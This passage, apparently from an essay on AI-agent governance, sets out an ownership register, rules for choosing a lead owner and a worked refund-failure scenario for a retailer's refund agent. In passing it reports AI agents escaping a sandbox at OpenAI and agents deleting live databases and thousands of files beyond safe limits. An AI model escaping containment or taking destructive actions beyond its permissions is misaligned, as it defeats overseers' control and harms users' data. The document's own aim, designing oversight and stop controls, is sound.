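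| The safety case | Perhaps prevent: ask for proof that a freeze holds | Perhaps prevent: ask what the role could delete | Perhaps prevent: refuse the test until the argument covered an escape |

The configuration's owner could most directly have prevented the first two incidents. At OpenAI, the configuration's owner could have confirmed that the sandbox was set up as designed and still missed the danger, because the agents found a way around the design. Someone signing a safety case should have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed, though the Nimrod signatures show that a signatory might not have asked.

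The owner of the outcome class was best placed to make repairs, partly because that owner can act before anyone agrees on the cause. In October 2026 a Swedish reality show lost the finished cut of its upcoming season. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed reports that an AI agent had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed human error and a failed backup (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In either case, whoever answered for lost footage would have needed a working backup.

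Holding the policy's owner answerable looks weak in this table because the rules were mostly sound and the agents broke them. In Robodebt, by contrast, the software followed an unlawful rule. The three incidents were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show which kind of failure is more common, and none of them resembles a refund agent that makes thousands of small payments without drawing attention.

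Fixing one company's product also does little to protect anyone else. A year after Replit separated its databases, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights and that backups restored only part of the data. Knight Capital had the same problem within a single firm when it repaired one system and left the others unchecked.

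### A combined register for the refund agent

No single owner could have dealt with all three incidents, so the retailer would do better to appoint several and write down what each one controls. The following register is illustrative and doesn't come from any law or standard. It assumes the retailer has given each person the powers that fair ownership requires.

| What is owned | Owner | May change | May stop | Who settles a dispute |
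|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing policy | Finance manager | The refund rules and the cases the agent may decide | Any kind of refund, by removing it from the agent's list | Chief operating officer |
| Agent configuration | Engineering lead | The model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory | The agent | Chief operating officer |
| Outcome class: wrongful payments and refusals | Head of payments | The error allowance, the daily limit and the sampling | The agent | Chief operating officer |
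| Checkpoints: refunds above $500 and disputed refusals | Customer-service manager | Who reviews these cases and how long they have | Any case at a checkpoint, and all new batches | Head of payments |
| Individual task | Service clerk | Which cases go into a batch | The clerk's own batch | Customer-service manager |
| Safety case, and any harm that nobody else owns | Chief operating officer | The conditions under which the agent may run | The agent | The board |

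Owners can stop anything their row in the register allows them to stop without asking anyone, and the retailer shouldn't punish them if a halt turns out to be unnecessary. Restarting requires the agreement of whoever is leading the response. While two owners disagree, the agent stays off or keeps its stricter setting. The stops and error counts should run on systems the agent can't alter, given what OpenAI found about its own monitoring.

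Most disputes will be about money or time. Suppose the number of refunds above $500 rises from 30 a day to 90 before Christmas. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 15 hours a day, or nearly two people's shifts. The customer-service manager wants to raise the review threshold to $1,000, and the finance manager refuses. The chief operating officer can pay for a second reviewer or accept the added risk, and has to record the choice and the reason.

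### Choosing the lead owner

Each failure also needs one lead owner, who coordinates the response and explains it afterwards. The retailer could choose that person by working through four rules in order and stopping at the first that applies:

1. **Severity.** If someone could be hurt, the retailer may have broken the law or the loss could exceed $100,000, the chief operating officer leads.
2. **Reversibility.** If the harm came from an action that the retailer can't easily undo and that needed a person's approval, the customer-service manager leads. A $2,000 refund to the wrong person is an example.
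3. **Volume.** If the same mistake affects more than 20 cases, the head of payments leads, because she can stop them all at once.
4. **Control over the behaviour.** In any other case, the person who can change the behaviour leads. That means the finance manager for an unclear rule, the engineering lead for a misread record and the clerk for a case that should never have gone to the agent.

The person who can change the behaviour makes the repair, even if someone else leads the response to the incident. For instance, the chief operating officer might lead the response to a data leak while the engineering lead fixes the email tool.

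The retailer has to decide in advance which actions are reversible, and should do so by trying to reverse them. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and the developer who gave Claude Opus 5 unrestricted rights turned out to have incomplete backups.

An agent that acts at high volume needs automatic limits as well as a lead owner. In September 2026 a developer alleged that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). That is about 466 files a second, too fast for any owner to step in.

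If Amazon had used these rules, a temporary interruption to one cost-tracking tool would probably have fallen under the fourth rule. The lead would then have been whoever could narrow the role's permissions, not necessarily the engineer using Kiro that day. Under the first rule, OpenAI's break-in would have gone straight to a senior executive.

### The 600 refunds under the register

Suppose the refund agent works from 8:00 to 18:00 and handles 300 cases an hour, 60 of which are bad once the date format changes. Suppose also that the engineering lead still hasn't installed the date check, so the fault gets through.

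At 9:00 the person who samples refunds draws 20 of the first hour's cases. At least two will very probably be wrong, which is enough to halt the agent. Checking takes two minutes per case, so it ends by 9:40, when the agent has paid about 100 bad refunds, worth $8,000 in total. If the sample misses the fault, the $10,000 limit stops the agent at about 10:05.

Nobody is hurt, the possible loss is below $100,000 and no single payment needed approval, so the first two rules don't apply. The third does, so the head of payments takes the lead. She keeps the agent off, and the customer-service manager sends new cases to the clerks, who need two minutes for each. Keeping up with 300 cases an hour would take ten clerks, so some customers will have to wait.

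The engineering lead compares a bad refund with the order-history tool's original reply and sees the new date format. This takes minutes if the log recorded the date exactly as the tool sent it. The lead then corrects how the sub-agent reads dates, adds the missing check and tests the agent on 6,000 known orders in the new format.

Once the cause is clear, a program can recheck the purchase dates in all 500 of the morning's cases. The head of payments should include the refusals, because the same misreading may have made some recent purchases look old. The retailer owes money to customers who were wrongly refused and should contact them first. The head of payments also decides whether to ask customers who were wrongly refunded to return $80 each, and whether the tool supplier broke its contract by changing the format without notice.

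The new format voided the safety case, so the agent can't restart until the chief operating officer has approved a revised one. If the engineering lead wants to restart at noon and the head of payments wants another day of tests, the chief operating officer decides.

Afterwards, the engineering lead and the chief operating officer still have to explain the missing date check. The head of payments reports the loss, which accounts for 100 of the 180 errors allowed that month. The finance manager's rule was clear and the clerk sent the right cases, so neither is at fault.

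The hourly sample cuts the loss from $48,000 to $8,000. The retailer could have paid for the sample without a register, but before the bad day nobody there had the job of asking for the sample.

### Whether six owners are too many

One objection is that the register brings back the confusion that single ownership was meant to end. With six owners listed, each can assume that another is watching. The coding agents in the sepsis experiment did better with one lead than with shared responsibility.

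Defenders of the register can reply that it still has one accountable person per row. The finance manager is accountable for the definition of "bought", and the engineering lead for whether the agent applies it. The chief operating officer decides questions that involve both.

That reply is good but incomplete, because the Nimrod safety case failed even though the organisations behind it had separate jobs. The register has two protections that those organisations lacked. From the start, the chief operating officer owns any harm that has no other owner, and several people can halt the agent without first agreeing whose problem it is. Neither protection helps if the chief operating officer signs papers without reading them.

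The retailer can easily test for confusion by giving the six owners descriptions of ten invented failures and asking each of them, separately, who would lead the response. If they disagree about more than one or two, the rules need rewriting before a real failure happens. The chief operating officer should also count the disputes that reach the office, since one a week would suggest that the boundaries are in the wrong places.

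A small business would need fewer names in its register. If the sole trader who refunded the kettle ran the same agent, she could put her own name in every row, except perhaps the clerk's.
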